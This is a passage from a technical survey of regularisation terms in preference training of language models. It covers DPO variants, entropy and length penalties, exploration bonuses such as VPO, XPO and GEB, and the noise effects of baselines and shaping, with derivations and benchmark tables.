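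In their experiments, Liu, Lu and colleagues kept eta at 0.005 and trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. With the term, the likelihood of preferred responses fell less. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting models beat their DPO counterparts on 56% and 54% of 150 prompts, but these differences could easily be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rates were 23.28% against 21.15% for DPO with one model, and 15.51% against 15.36% with the other. All the comparisons favour the term, but the improvements are small compared with the 11 points that Pang and colleagues found on GSM8K.

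### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference policy. It subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function:

    −log sigma( r_hat(x,y_w) − r_hat(x,y_l) − lambda × max( 0, −r_hat(x,y_w) ) )

The original experiments used whole-number weights from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024). (A different method from 2026 has the same abbreviation, DPOP. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) leaves the pairwise loss as it is and adds a penalty beside it on the response that the reference policy would produce by always taking its likeliest next token.)

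The penalty changes the target if labels disagree, even though it switches off for a preferred response that gains probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so any policy other than the reference makes some response less likely than the reference does. When labels disagree, that response sometimes wins a comparison, and each win triggers the penalty. In the running example, with all three pairs compared equally often, the optimum is the reference policy once lambda exceeds about 5.3, whatever beta is. The penalty for lowering the probability of A or C then outweighs any gain from fitting the labels by raising B's.

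Datasets with one label per pair avoid this, because a rejected response may never win a comparison. But the penalty is then too weak to determine the resulting policy. Cho, Oh and colleagues point out that the loss on a single pair still reaches its minimum when the rejected response has probability zero, even if the preferred one is unlikely. They trained a tiny network on four prompts with four responses each, two of which never appeared in the data. For one prompt, DPO-Positive left the preferred response about as likely as it was at the start, and responses outside the data gained probability.

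Bounded DPO instead replaces pi(y_l|x) in the loss with a mixture of the policy and the reference policy. Making the rejected response ever less likely can then lower the loss by only a limited amount. On a single pair, the optimal policy always gives the preferred response, and if every training step lowers the loss, the preferred response's probability cannot fall below a fixed fraction of its starting value. This does not guarantee that the policy is close to the target.

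The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 models. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Cho, Oh and colleagues ran each configuration once, so gaps of a point or so are weak evidence. The supervised term, which raised the GSM8K score by 11 points in Pang's experiment, was slightly harmful here. In a separate run on 1% of the data for 100 epochs, it pushed the preferred responses' probability towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference. DPO-Positive stayed close to the reference, as expected from its penalty.

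### The pretraining mix

OpenAI's developers mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training to recover the benchmark scores that training on customers' prompts had cost. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the objective as

    J(pi) + gamma × (average log-probability of pretraining text)

Here gamma is a weight and not a discount.

Adding a term that rewards predicting pretraining text barely changes the target for a policy that can take any form. A customer's prompt and a passage of pretraining text are different inputs, so an unrestricted policy can maximise both parts of the objective by answering the first optimally and predicting the second as well as possible. The two parts conflict only where a pretraining document begins with exactly the text of a prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for both inputs, however, so the term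 changes the trained model a great deal.

The results fit this description. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the drops in score on every benchmark tested, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. On two reading-comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, one value of gamma reversed the decline with very little loss of reward, although the main models still scored below GPT-3 on both tests and on translation. Raising beta worked less well, since it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored either score. The drift penalty applies to answers to customers' prompts, where it competes directly with the reward, whereas the pretraining term acts mostly elsewhere. Labellers' preferences changed little with the mix. The paper gives no theoretical guarantee for the mix.

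### Entropy bonuses

The entropy of a policy is the average of −log pi(y|x) over its own responses. It is zero if the policy always gives the same answer and large if it spreads its probability widely. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy, and a policy that no longer varies its answers can't discover better ones, so developers often add a bonus equal to the entropy times a coefficient, a.

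The new optimum follows from collecting the logarithms. For one prompt, the objective with the bonus is

    sum over y of pi(y|x) [ r(x,y) + beta log pi_ref(y|x) − (beta + a) log pi(y|x) ]

This has the form of J with a drift weight of beta + a, a uniform reference policy, and beta log pi_ref(y|x) as part of the reward. Its maximum is therefore

    pi(y|x) proportional to ( pi_ref(y|x)^beta × exp( r(x,y) ) )^( 1/(beta + a) )

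The entropy bonus divides rewards by beta + a instead of beta, and it raises the reference probabilities to the power beta/(beta + a), which reduces their influence. Raising beta also divides rewards by a larger number, but it leaves the reference probabilities unchanged. In the running example with beta = 1, an entropy bonus of weight 1 gives (0.376, 0.480, 0.144), while doubling beta gives (0.448, 0.443, 0.109). B is still the most likely answer with the bonus, but with the larger beta it is slightly behind A, which the reference policy favours.

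The formula also equals the old target raised to the power beta/(beta + a) and rescaled, so an entropy bonus flattens the target but keeps the responses in the same order of probability. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, that a weighted sum of KL penalties towards two policies equals a single penalty towards their geometric mixture. The entropy bonus is the case where the second policy is uniform.

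For text, the uniform policy is a strange one to move towards, because most possible responses are wrong and most are long. If a task gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no drift penalty and a = 0.1, the optimal policy makes each correct response e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as each wrong one. If there are a million wrong responses for every correct one, that policy is still wrong 98% of the time.

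An entropy bonus also favors longer responses. Suppose the reference policy ends its response with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise picks one of ten equally likely tokens. If a is one ninth of beta, the optimum raises each reference probability to the power 0.9. The ten tokens, each with probability 0.099, then have a combined weight of 1.25, so the total weight of responses of a given length grows by a quarter with each additional token. If rewards are bounded, the optimal policy writes almost to the length limit. Code usually averages the entropy over tokens or treats the text so far as fixed, which avoids this incentive, but the formula then no longer describes the optimum exactly.

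Entropy typically falls throughout reasoning training with GRPO. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* that earlier entropy bonuses gave limited or inconsistent gains. They examined a method from 2025 that samples extra responses at a raised temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, and trains the policy towards the correct responses. This method could work because it finds rare, useful responses, or because averaging the gradient over a flatter distribution pushes the policy towards a flatter distribution too.

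To separate the two explanations, they varied where the samples came from and which distribution they averaged the gradient over, using per-token weights to convert from one distribution to the other.

| Samples from | Gradient averaged over | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary policy | ordinary policy | collapses |
| flattened policy | flattened policy | stays up |
| ordinary policy | flattened policy | stays up |
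| flattened policy | ordinary policy | collapses |

Only the averaging mattered. Their own method therefore applies the weights to ordinary samples and raises the temperature whenever entropy falls below a chosen level. They report an average improvement of about 20% over GRPO on seven benchmarks.

Their term can also interfere less with the reward than an entropy bonus does. It multiplies each response's gradient by that response's reward, so wrong answers contribute nothing, whereas an entropy bonus also encourages variety among wrong answers. With no drift penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, and the term can favour those that spread probability over several correct answers.

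### How strongly a length term acts

Even a reward of 0.01 per token gives a response a total reward 1 higher than that of a response 100 tokens shorter. With beta = 0.1, this multiplies the longer response's odds under the target policy by e^10, about 22,000, and a penalty of the same size divides them by the same factor.

The average length can be even more sensitive than these odds suggest, because the term applies to every token. Suppose the reference policy ends its response with probability 0.01 at each step, for an average of 100 tokens, and the rewards are otherwise equal. At beta = 0.1, a penalty of 0.01 per token cuts the average to about 10 tokens, and a penalty of 0.001 halves it to 50. A bonus of 0.01 has no sensible optimum, because each extra token raises a response's weight by more than the reference policy lowers it, so responses run to the length limit.

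### Correcting a reward that favours length

This sensitivity is the best reason to change the target deliberately. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, people choose the one that is 100 tokens longer 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to their labels scores the longer answer higher by log 1.5, or 0.405. At beta = 0.1, the target policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by 1.5^10, or about 58. A mild preference among annotators therefore becomes a strong one in the policy, even when training optimizes the objective correctly.

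If the reward equals quality plus c times length, subtracting c times length leaves the target the developer wanted. In this example c is 0.00405 per token. R-DPO makes the same correction inside the DPO loss, where a bonus of alpha times length lowers the reward in the target by that amount, so alpha should equal c. Setting alpha to 2c would replace the bias towards long answers with an equally strong bias towards short ones.

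Estimating c is difficult because people may prefer longer answers for their content, so the estimate needs pairs that differ in length but not in quality. A constant c per token is also a simplification, since a hundred extra tokens may impress readers when the answer is short and annoy them when it is long. Still, if a developer knows that the reward favours length and doesn't correct it, the objective keeps aiming at the wrong policy.

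Another remedy is to train a reward model that ignores length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) notes that this works only for learned rewards. When an automatic checker scores the answers, there is no biased reward model to fix, but responses still get longer during training because longer reasoning slightly raises the chance of a correct answer.

### Adding a penalty or multiplying by one

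Most length penalties add a term lambda × S to the reward R, where S is lower for longer responses. Li, Lou and colleagues argue for multiplying instead, with

    new reward = R / ( 1 + alpha × length / (average length in the group) )

When every response that GRPO samples for a prompt is wrong, an additive length penalty still favors the shorter ones, so the policy can increase its reward by stopping early without solving the problem. With a penalty of 0.001 per token and a reward of 1 for correctness, an immediate wrong answer scores higher than a correct one that needs more than 1,000 tokens. A multiplicative penalty gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, whatever its length. In the reported experiments, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every strength tried, while the task reward kept rising with the multiplicative penalty.

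For a checker that gives only 0 or 1, the distinction matters less than it seems. Many additive methods penalise only correct answers, and then

    R − lambda × R × s = R × ( 1 − lambda × s )

for any length score s, so the penalty is already a multiplication. What differs is the shape of the length score, and that can matter a great deal. The table gives accuracy and average length after 800 training steps, with the number after each method's name showing its token limit or strength.

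| Method | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cut off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cut off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Penalty on correct answers, 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Penalty on correct answers, 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Division by relative length | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

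The penalties on correct answers take the difference between each answer's length and the group's average, then divide it by the group's standard deviation. They lowered scores by up to 27 points on the easier benchmark, MATH-500, but did not lower them on the harder one. The fixed cut-offs lowered scores on the harder benchmark but not on MATH-500. Li, Lou and colleagues' method was the only one that shortened the answers and improved both scores.

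Multiplication is a problem when the reward comes from a reward model, because comparisons determine such a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and adding a constant before multiplying changes the result. If a score is negative, shrinking it moves it closer to zero, so the longer of two equally bad responses gets the higher reward. Their analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Outside that range, a developer has to choose a zero point, and the target depends on that choice. An additive penalty avoids this problem because the constant for each prompt still drops out.

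### Long correct answers and short wrong ones

A length penalty can push the policy away from correct answers even if it never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six responses, three of them correct. Without a penalty, each correct response has an advantage of 1. The penalty reduces the rewards of the correct responses to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The average reward over the group is then 0.255, and the advantage of the longest correct response falls to about −0.17, so GRPO makes that response less likely.

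The conflict they attribute to GRPO's comparison of responses with the group's average comes from the reward itself, which is little more than a quarter as large for the longest correct answer as for the shortest. Subtracting an average doesn't change the expected gradient. The policy's average reward at that point is above 0.2, so lowering the probability of a response worth 0.2 raises the penalised reward.

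DRPO avoids the conflict by applying the length preference only among correct answers. It trains the policy towards the distribution

    (current policy's distribution over correct answers) × exp( length reward / lambda ), rescaled

and separately lowers the likelihood of wrong answers. This is the formula for the KL-regularised optimum again, with the policy's own correct answers as the reference. It moves the target towards brevity but gives a long correct answer a weaker push upwards and never a push down. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 77% shorter for a 1.1% loss of performance, whereas the next-best method lost 4.3% for a 68% reduction.

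Shorter answers can be more accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with several kinds and strengths of length control. In many cases accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a length penalty, when its answers ran to more than 12,000 tokens. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, however, did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

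The length penalty must have produced this gain by helping training get closer to a good policy within a limited number of steps. A biased reward can't explain the gain, because the checker's score doesn't depend on length. Even without a penalty, the best possible policy would answer every problem correctly, so a penalty couldn't improve on it.

Nohara and colleagues also measured how often the most common answer among many samples was correct. That share kept rising as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of single samples had stopped improving or begun to fall. Longer reasoning also made more of the individual samples differ from the most common answer. A developer who takes one answer per question would therefore choose a stronger length penalty than one who samples many answers and takes a vote.

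## Exploration bonuses

The terms covered so far change what a model learns from a given set of labels or a given reward. An exploration bonus also changes which responses get labeled next. In online preference training, the current policy writes pairs of responses, people or a judge model label them, the developer retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats. A response that the policy never writes never gets a label, even if it is the best one.

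### When ordinary sampling fails

The simplest online method repeats DPO in this way and relies on random sampling for variety. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can be extremely slow. For any beta below about 0.087, they construct a problem with two responses and one comparison per round. On this problem, there is a fixed positive probability that every policy online DPO trains in the first exp(1/(8 beta))/2 rounds falls short of the best value of J by at least 1/8. That is 134,000 rounds at beta = 0.01 and 36 billion at beta = 0.005.

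In this construction, the reference policy rarely gives the better response. At beta = 0.01, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds under the target policy by e^100, so the target can strongly favour a response that the reference gives once in a million samples. No label can reflect that advantage until the policy generates the response. This is a worst case, and a well-trained starting model may already produce good responses often enough for them to be labelled.

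### Optimism and the reward-shift loophole

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning theory is optimism in the face of uncertainty. Many reward models fit the labels about equally well, and the learner prefers one of these that predicts a high return. If the prediction is correct, the policy trained on that reward model does well. If it is wrong, the policy's new responses get poor labels, which correct the next reward model.

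For the KL-regularised objective, the promised return is J*(r), the highest value of J that any policy can reach under the reward r. For one prompt it equals beta log Z(x). The optimistic reward model then minimises

    (preference loss of r) − alpha J*(r)

where alpha sets the strength of the bonus.

This loss has no minimum. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to every reward leaves the preference loss unchanged but raises J* by that constant. In the three-response example, adding 5 to every reward lowers the combined loss by 5 alpha, and adding 5 million lowers it further, but neither changes the target policy. So the bonus has no definite effect until the developer decides where zero lies on the reward scale.

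### How the zero point decides what the bonus does

Any reward equals the implicit reward of its own optimal policy plus a constant for the prompt:

    r(x,y) = beta log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) + beta log Z(x)

DPO's representation sets Z(x) = 1, so J* is beta log 1 = 0 for every policy. The bonus is therefore constant and has no effect.

Cen and colleagues instead choose a calibration policy, pi_cal, and require the average reward under it to be zero. Averaging both sides of the equation over responses from pi_cal gives

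    0 = beta × (average of log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) under pi_cal) + beta log Z(x)

and therefore

    J*(r) = −beta × (average of log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) under pi_cal)

The bonus now depends on the policy. Substituting it into the combined loss and dropping the part that contains only pi_ref gives

    (DPO loss) + alpha × beta × (average of log pi(y|x) under pi_cal)

Up to a constant, the second term, which is the bonus, equals −alpha × beta × KL( pi_cal || pi ), where pi_cal is the calibration policy. Minimising it therefore pushes the policy away from pi_cal, making pi_cal's responses less likely.

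Chen and colleagues reach the same loss without restricting the rewards. They subtract the average reward under pi_cal from J*, so shifting the reward doesn't change the difference. The choice of zero point doesn't affect the target for a given reward, because of the prompt-only rule, but it does affect which reward the bonus favours, as the table shows for four possible zero points.

| What is set to zero | J* in terms of the policy | Effect of the bonus | J* in the example |
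|---|---|---|---|
| log Z(x) | 0 | none | 0 |
| Average reward under pi_cal | beta KL( pi_ref \|\| pi ), if pi_cal is pi_ref | pushes away from the reference | 0.229 |
| Average reward under the policy itself | −beta KL( pi \|\| pi_ref ) | pulls towards the reference | −0.205 |
| Highest reward | −beta log( largest value of pi / pi_ref ) | pulls towards the reference | −0.671 |

The same labels and the same idea of optimism can therefore produce no exploration, more exploration or less.

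If every response has its own adjustable logit, a gradient step on the calibrated bonus changes that logit in proportion to pi(y|x) − pi_cal(y|x). So even with calibration, the bonus doesn't simply favour unseen responses, but raises the logits of those already likelier under the policy than under pi_cal and lowers the logits of those less likely. When the policy starts out equal to pi_cal, the bonus's average effect is zero, and at first it only amplifies changes started by the labels or sampling noise.

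The global minimum can be very different from that first step. Suppose pi_cal gives one response 99.99% of the time and another 0.01%, and there are no labels yet. Raising the rare response's probability to 99% gives a divergence from pi_cal of about 4.60, while lowering it to one in a hundred million gives only 0.0008. A learner that compared all policies would therefore raise it and try the rare response, but gradient descent from pi_cal might never find that policy. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus makes the loss non-convex, and expect optimisation to get harder as beta shrinks.

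### Which methods have the flaw

Three methods from 2024 use a bonus of this kind. Cen and colleagues propose value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), Xie and colleagues propose exploratory preference optimization (XPO), and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) proposes SELM.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind such bonuses fails. Their Lemma 3.1 compares a reward model trained on the preference loss alone with one trained on the preference loss minus a multiple of J*. It concludes that both lead to the same policies under a KL penalty. The proof replaces the reward with the log-ratio of the policy to the reference, after which the bonus becomes the logarithm of

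    sum over y of pi_ref(y|x) × pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) = 1

and vanishes.

The algebra is correct, but replacing the reward with the log-ratio sets Z(x) = 1, which is the only zero point in the table that makes the bonus constant. Without some choice of zero point, the loss for the lemma's second reward model has no minimum, so that model doesn't exist. The lemma therefore shows that an uncalibrated J* is useless as a bonus, as Cen and colleagues had warned, but leaves open whether a calibrated one is useful.

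None of the three methods trains on the uncalibrated version:

- VPO calibrates explicitly, in the first assumption of the paper.
- SELM's introduction describes the bonus as the highest reward, which has the loophole. The objective it goes on to derive subtracts the reward of a response from the reference policy, which is calibration with pi_cal = pi_ref.
- XPO never uses J* by itself. Its bonus is the log-probability of sampled reference responses, and it comes from a formula for the policy's shortfall.

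Li and colleagues attribute the uncalibrated formulation to both Zhang's and Cen's papers in their main text. They acknowledge in their appendix that the losses used in practice work, and credit "various adaptations and approximations". For VPO and SELM, the adaptation is the calibration.

They also object that VPO's online experiments use rejected responses in place of pi_cal, because rejected responses don't have an average reward of zero. But the zero-average condition applies to the reward, and any reward can be shifted to meet it for any calibration policy. A better objection is that VPO's theorem assumes a fixed calibration policy, while the rejected responses change as the policy does.

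Li and colleagues find that the uncalibrated bonus does harm with penalties other than KL. With the forward KL divergence, for instance, the bonus becomes the average of log( pi / pi_ref ) under the reference policy, which is highest when the policy equals the reference. They prove that a wide family of divergences creates the same pull towards the reference, and conclude that the earlier methods' adaptations can't extend beyond KL.

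This conclusion is too strong, because calibrating to the reference policy also removes the pull under other divergences. The calibrated value of a reward is the best that any policy can achieve for

    (average reward) − (average reward under pi_ref) − (penalty)

The reference policy scores zero, so the best score is never negative, and it is zero only when staying at the reference is optimal. Raising the best score favours rewards that lead the policy away from the reference, whichever divergence the penalty uses. For divergences other than KL, the formula is less simple, but the bonus is still optimistic.

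### What the regret guarantees cover

Xie and colleagues' argument for the bonus starts from an exact formula. Write e(y) for the policy's implicit reward minus the true reward. For any comparison distribution nu, the shortfall J(pi*) − J(pi) equals

    beta × (average of log pi(y|x) − log pi*(y|x) under nu)
      + (average of e under pi) − (average of e under nu)

The preference loss keeps the errors in the second line small on labeled responses. The bonus keeps the first line small by stopping the policy from giving nu's responses more probability than the target does. XPO uses the reference policy as nu and compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

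Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the shortfall of the best policy found in T rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

    (V + R) × exp(2R) × sqrt( C × log(number of policies) / T )

where total rewards lie between 0 and R, implicit rewards lie between −V and V, and C measures how well a single distribution can cover the responses of every policy the network can represent. Beta doesn't appear in the exponent, so the bound avoids the exponential cost of online DPO. But C can be enormous. For a policy that can take any form, it equals the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useful only if the network's own limits keep C small. The theorem also requires the exact minimum of the non-convex loss in every round.

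Cen and colleagues bound the regret, the total shortfall over all rounds, for rewards that are linear in d fixed features. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

    exp(2c + c/beta) × sqrt( kappa × d × T )

Here c limits the size of the reward's parameters, and kappa is the largest ratio of pi_cal to pi_ref. The bound on the average shortfall per round falls in proportion to 1/√T, but the factor multiplying 1/√T is large when beta is small. With c = 1 and beta = 0.1, that factor is about 163,000. Even if kappa and d were both 1, the bound would stay above 1 for 26 billion rounds.

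SELM's regret bound also grows as √T, with a factor exponential in the largest log-ratio between a policy and the reference. Under the target policy, log-ratios scale with reward divided by beta, so the bound implicitly grows exponentially with 1/beta. Zhang and colleagues credit the proof technique to Xie's paper. They prove the bound for a version of SELM that is closer to XPO than the one they tested.

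Chen and colleagues describe a later refinement, a 2025 method by Li and Yan, that updates the calibration policy during training by using the current policy as pi_cal. It samples the two responses from the current and previous policies. When the set of possible responses is finite, the method's regret grows as T to the power (beta + 1)/(beta + 2), with no factor exponential in 1/beta. At beta = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.52.

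With a fixed dataset, the bonus has the opposite sign and acts like a supervised term. Cen and colleagues prove that the shortfall after training on N comparisons is proportional to 1/√N if the data cover the target policy's responses well. In a test on ARC-Challenge, they paired each correct answer with each wrong one, used the correct answers as pi_cal, and trained three models for 3,000 steps. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after 1,000 steps, while VPO's held steady.

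### The general exploratory bonus

Li and colleagues require that the bonus for raising a response's probability fall as the reference policy makes that response more likely. Their replacement, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), meets this requirement with a family of terms built from a function u that decreases as pi(y|x) rises. Under a KL penalty, the bonus is the average of u over responses from the reference policy. They test three versions, based on −pi(y|x), 1/pi(y|x) and arctanh(1 − pi(y|x)). Choosing −log pi(y|x) gives the bonus used in XPO and SELM, so the family includes those earlier methods under KL.

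These functions behave very differently on long text. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10^−61. If applied to whole responses, the first function would have almost no gradient and the second would overwhelm every other term. One of the experiments used weights of 50 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the code presumably uses a rescaled probability.

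In practice, Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on rejected responses, to avoid lowering the likelihood of preferred ones. DPO already lowers the likelihood of rejected responses, so part of any gain may come from strengthening that effect on the same pairs rather than from exploration.

Their main experiment ran three rounds of training on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model supplying the labels. They then sampled 64 responses to each held-out prompt and compared them with the starting model's. The table gives win rates in percent under a KL penalty.

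| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| Uncalibrated bonus | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, −pi | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, 1/pi | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.71 | 74.98 |

The uncalibrated bonus matched DPO exactly, as the lemma implies. Under two other divergences, it did worse than no bonus in three of four comparisons, with the win rate falling from 51.11% to 47.53% in one case. The new bonuses did at least as well as the older ones, but beat DPO by at most 2.6 points. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on chat benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds, so these rankings are uncertain.

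A test on mathematics gave larger differences. Li and colleagues removed problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000 for training. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On OlympiadBench, DPO scored 57.78% and the new bonuses scored 64.59% to 65.78%. On AIME 2025, DPO scored 23.23% and the new bonuses scored 28.23% to 29.48%. This supports the idea that a bonus helps most when the starting model rarely finds the correct answer. The test didn't include SELM, XPO or VPO, so it doesn't show that the new functions are better than the logarithm.

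### Better data or a different final policy

An exploration bonus can help by making the policy write more informative responses or by changing the loss that trains the final model. Only the second effect moves the optimum. With enough labels to link all the responses, plain DPO has the same optimum regardless of which pairs people compared. A developer can therefore use a bonus while collecting data, then train the final model on all the labels with plain DPO, without changing the target policy.

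The first round of an experiment helps separate the two effects, because both methods train on responses from the same starting model and the bonus can't yet have improved the data. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 from Xie's and Zhang's papers.

| Starting model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | DPO | 23.27 | 23.68 | 27.33 |
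| Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | XPO | 22.14 | 24.65 | 29.35 |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |

In all three comparisons, the bonus gave little or no advantage in round 1 and an advantage of 1.5 to 2.1 points by round 3. Better data would produce this pattern, but so would random variation or the accumulated effect of the changed loss. VPO doesn't show this pattern. In Cen and colleagues' version of the Zephyr experiment, it scored 22.53%, 21.84% and 22.15% in rounds 1, 2 and 3, so it led Zhang's DPO results in round 1 but no longer did by round 3.

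Li and colleagues have more direct evidence that a bonus changes the data. In the last round, their models generated more responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. But the variety of wording barely changed. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% for DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% with the new bonuses.

If the bonus stays in the loss at a fixed strength, collecting more labels doesn't remove its effect. In the three-response example, suppose people compare all three pairs equally often, the preference loss is an average over comparisons, beta is 1, and pi_cal is the reference policy. The table shows the optimum with unlimited labels.

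| alpha | Optimal policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) |
| 0.01 | (0.354, 0.594, 0.052) |
| 0.1 | (0.275, 0.686, 0.039) |
| above about 0.185 | none |

In the last row, the loss falls without limit as the policy approaches always answering B. Calibration stops rewards from growing through a shared shift, but log pi(y|x) still has no lower bound. With one label per pair, the problem appears at any positive alpha, because a response that pi_cal can give may never win a comparison, and the loss then falls without limit as that response becomes less likely. The theorems avoid this by assuming bounded rewards or log-ratios. Developers have to rely on small weights and short training runs instead.

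The bonus fades only if its weight shrinks relative to the average preference loss. VPO's online objective sums the preference loss over all comparisons so far but includes the bonus as a single average, so with a fixed alpha the bonus's relative weight falls as 1/t after t comparisons. XPO sums both terms, so their balance stays fixed during a run, but its theorem sets alpha proportional to 1/√T for a run of T rounds, which gives the bonus less weight in longer runs.

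Zhang and colleagues expect the DPO loss to outweigh the bonus as labels accumulate. This doesn't happen in their practical algorithm, because each round averages the loss over a new portion of the data and keeps alpha fixed. The algorithm also replaces the reference policy after every round, which changes the target with or without a bonus. With the Zephyr model, an alpha of 0.0001 gave results close to plain DPO, and large values made the method less effective.

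Cen and colleagues gradually reduced the bonus in one experiment, in which they trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts over 5,000 steps. They divided alpha by the square root of one plus the number of steps completed, so alpha ended at about a seventieth of its initial value. The win rate against the starting model fluctuated more with the bonus than without it, especially at the larger alpha, but ended higher.

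## Why an unchanged target does not mean an unchanged trained model

A prompt-only term changes neither the target policy nor the expected gradient. But a training run estimates gradients from samples, updates a network of limited size, and learns from a finite set of labels. Two runs with the same target can therefore produce different models, and a term that doesn't affect the target can still help or harm training.

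### How a baseline changes the noise

To estimate the gradient of the average reward on a prompt, policy-gradient methods sample a response y and compute

    r(x,y) × gradient of log pi(y|x)

Most of them first subtract a baseline b(x), a number that doesn't depend on the sampled response. On average this changes the gradient by −b(x) times

    sum over y of pi(y|x) × gradient of log pi(y|x)
      = sum over y of gradient of pi(y|x) = gradient of 1 = 0

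The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The drift penalty doesn't affect this, because the baseline's contribution is a separate term.

Changing the baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate. In the three-response example, if each response has its own adjustable logit and the policy still equals the reference, the expected gradient has a squared length of 0.124 whatever the baseline. The table shows the variance of a one-sample gradient estimate and the number of samples that must be averaged to reduce that variance to 0.124.

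| Added to every reward | Variance from one sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 (subtracts the average reward) | 0.305 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1.002 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 23.08 | 186 |

Adding 5 to every reward does not change the target policy, but without a baseline it makes the gradient about 76 times as noisy as subtracting the average reward does. With a fixed number of samples, the two runs could produce very different policies.

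### Shaping as a head start for the critic

Potential-based shaping helps in a similar way. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting estimates comes from rewriting one formula. Q-learning corrects its estimate Q(s,a) in proportion to the error

    r + gamma max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

Write each estimate as Phi(s) plus a remainder R(s,a), and the error becomes

    r + [ gamma Phi(s') − Phi(s) ] + gamma max R(s',a') − R(s,a)

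This is the error of a learner that receives the shaping reward and stores only the part of each value that Phi does not already contain. A good potential leaves that learner less to learn, while a bad one adds errors it has to correct. With enough experience of every state and action, both learners reach the same values.

The same algebra applies to PPO's critic, even when it is a neural network. If the code adds Phi to the critic's output and leaves the reward unchanged, every one-step error is the same as with shaping. A developer who has a useful potential can therefore build it into the critic, where a mistake in handling the end of the response can't change the reward.

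Without a critic, shaping can act as a baseline. Some methods credit each token with only the rewards that come after it. If there is no discount and finished responses have a potential of zero, the shaping rewards from token t onwards add up to −Phi(s_t), so shaping subtracts Phi(s_t) from that token's credit. Phi(s_t) doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next, so the expected gradient stays the same and only its noise changes. In methods that compare the total rewards of different responses, such as RLOO, the shaping cancels entirely.

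### What GRPO's normalisation removes and distorts

Under GRPO, response i in a group has the advantage

    ( r_i − average reward in the group ) / ( standard deviation in the group )

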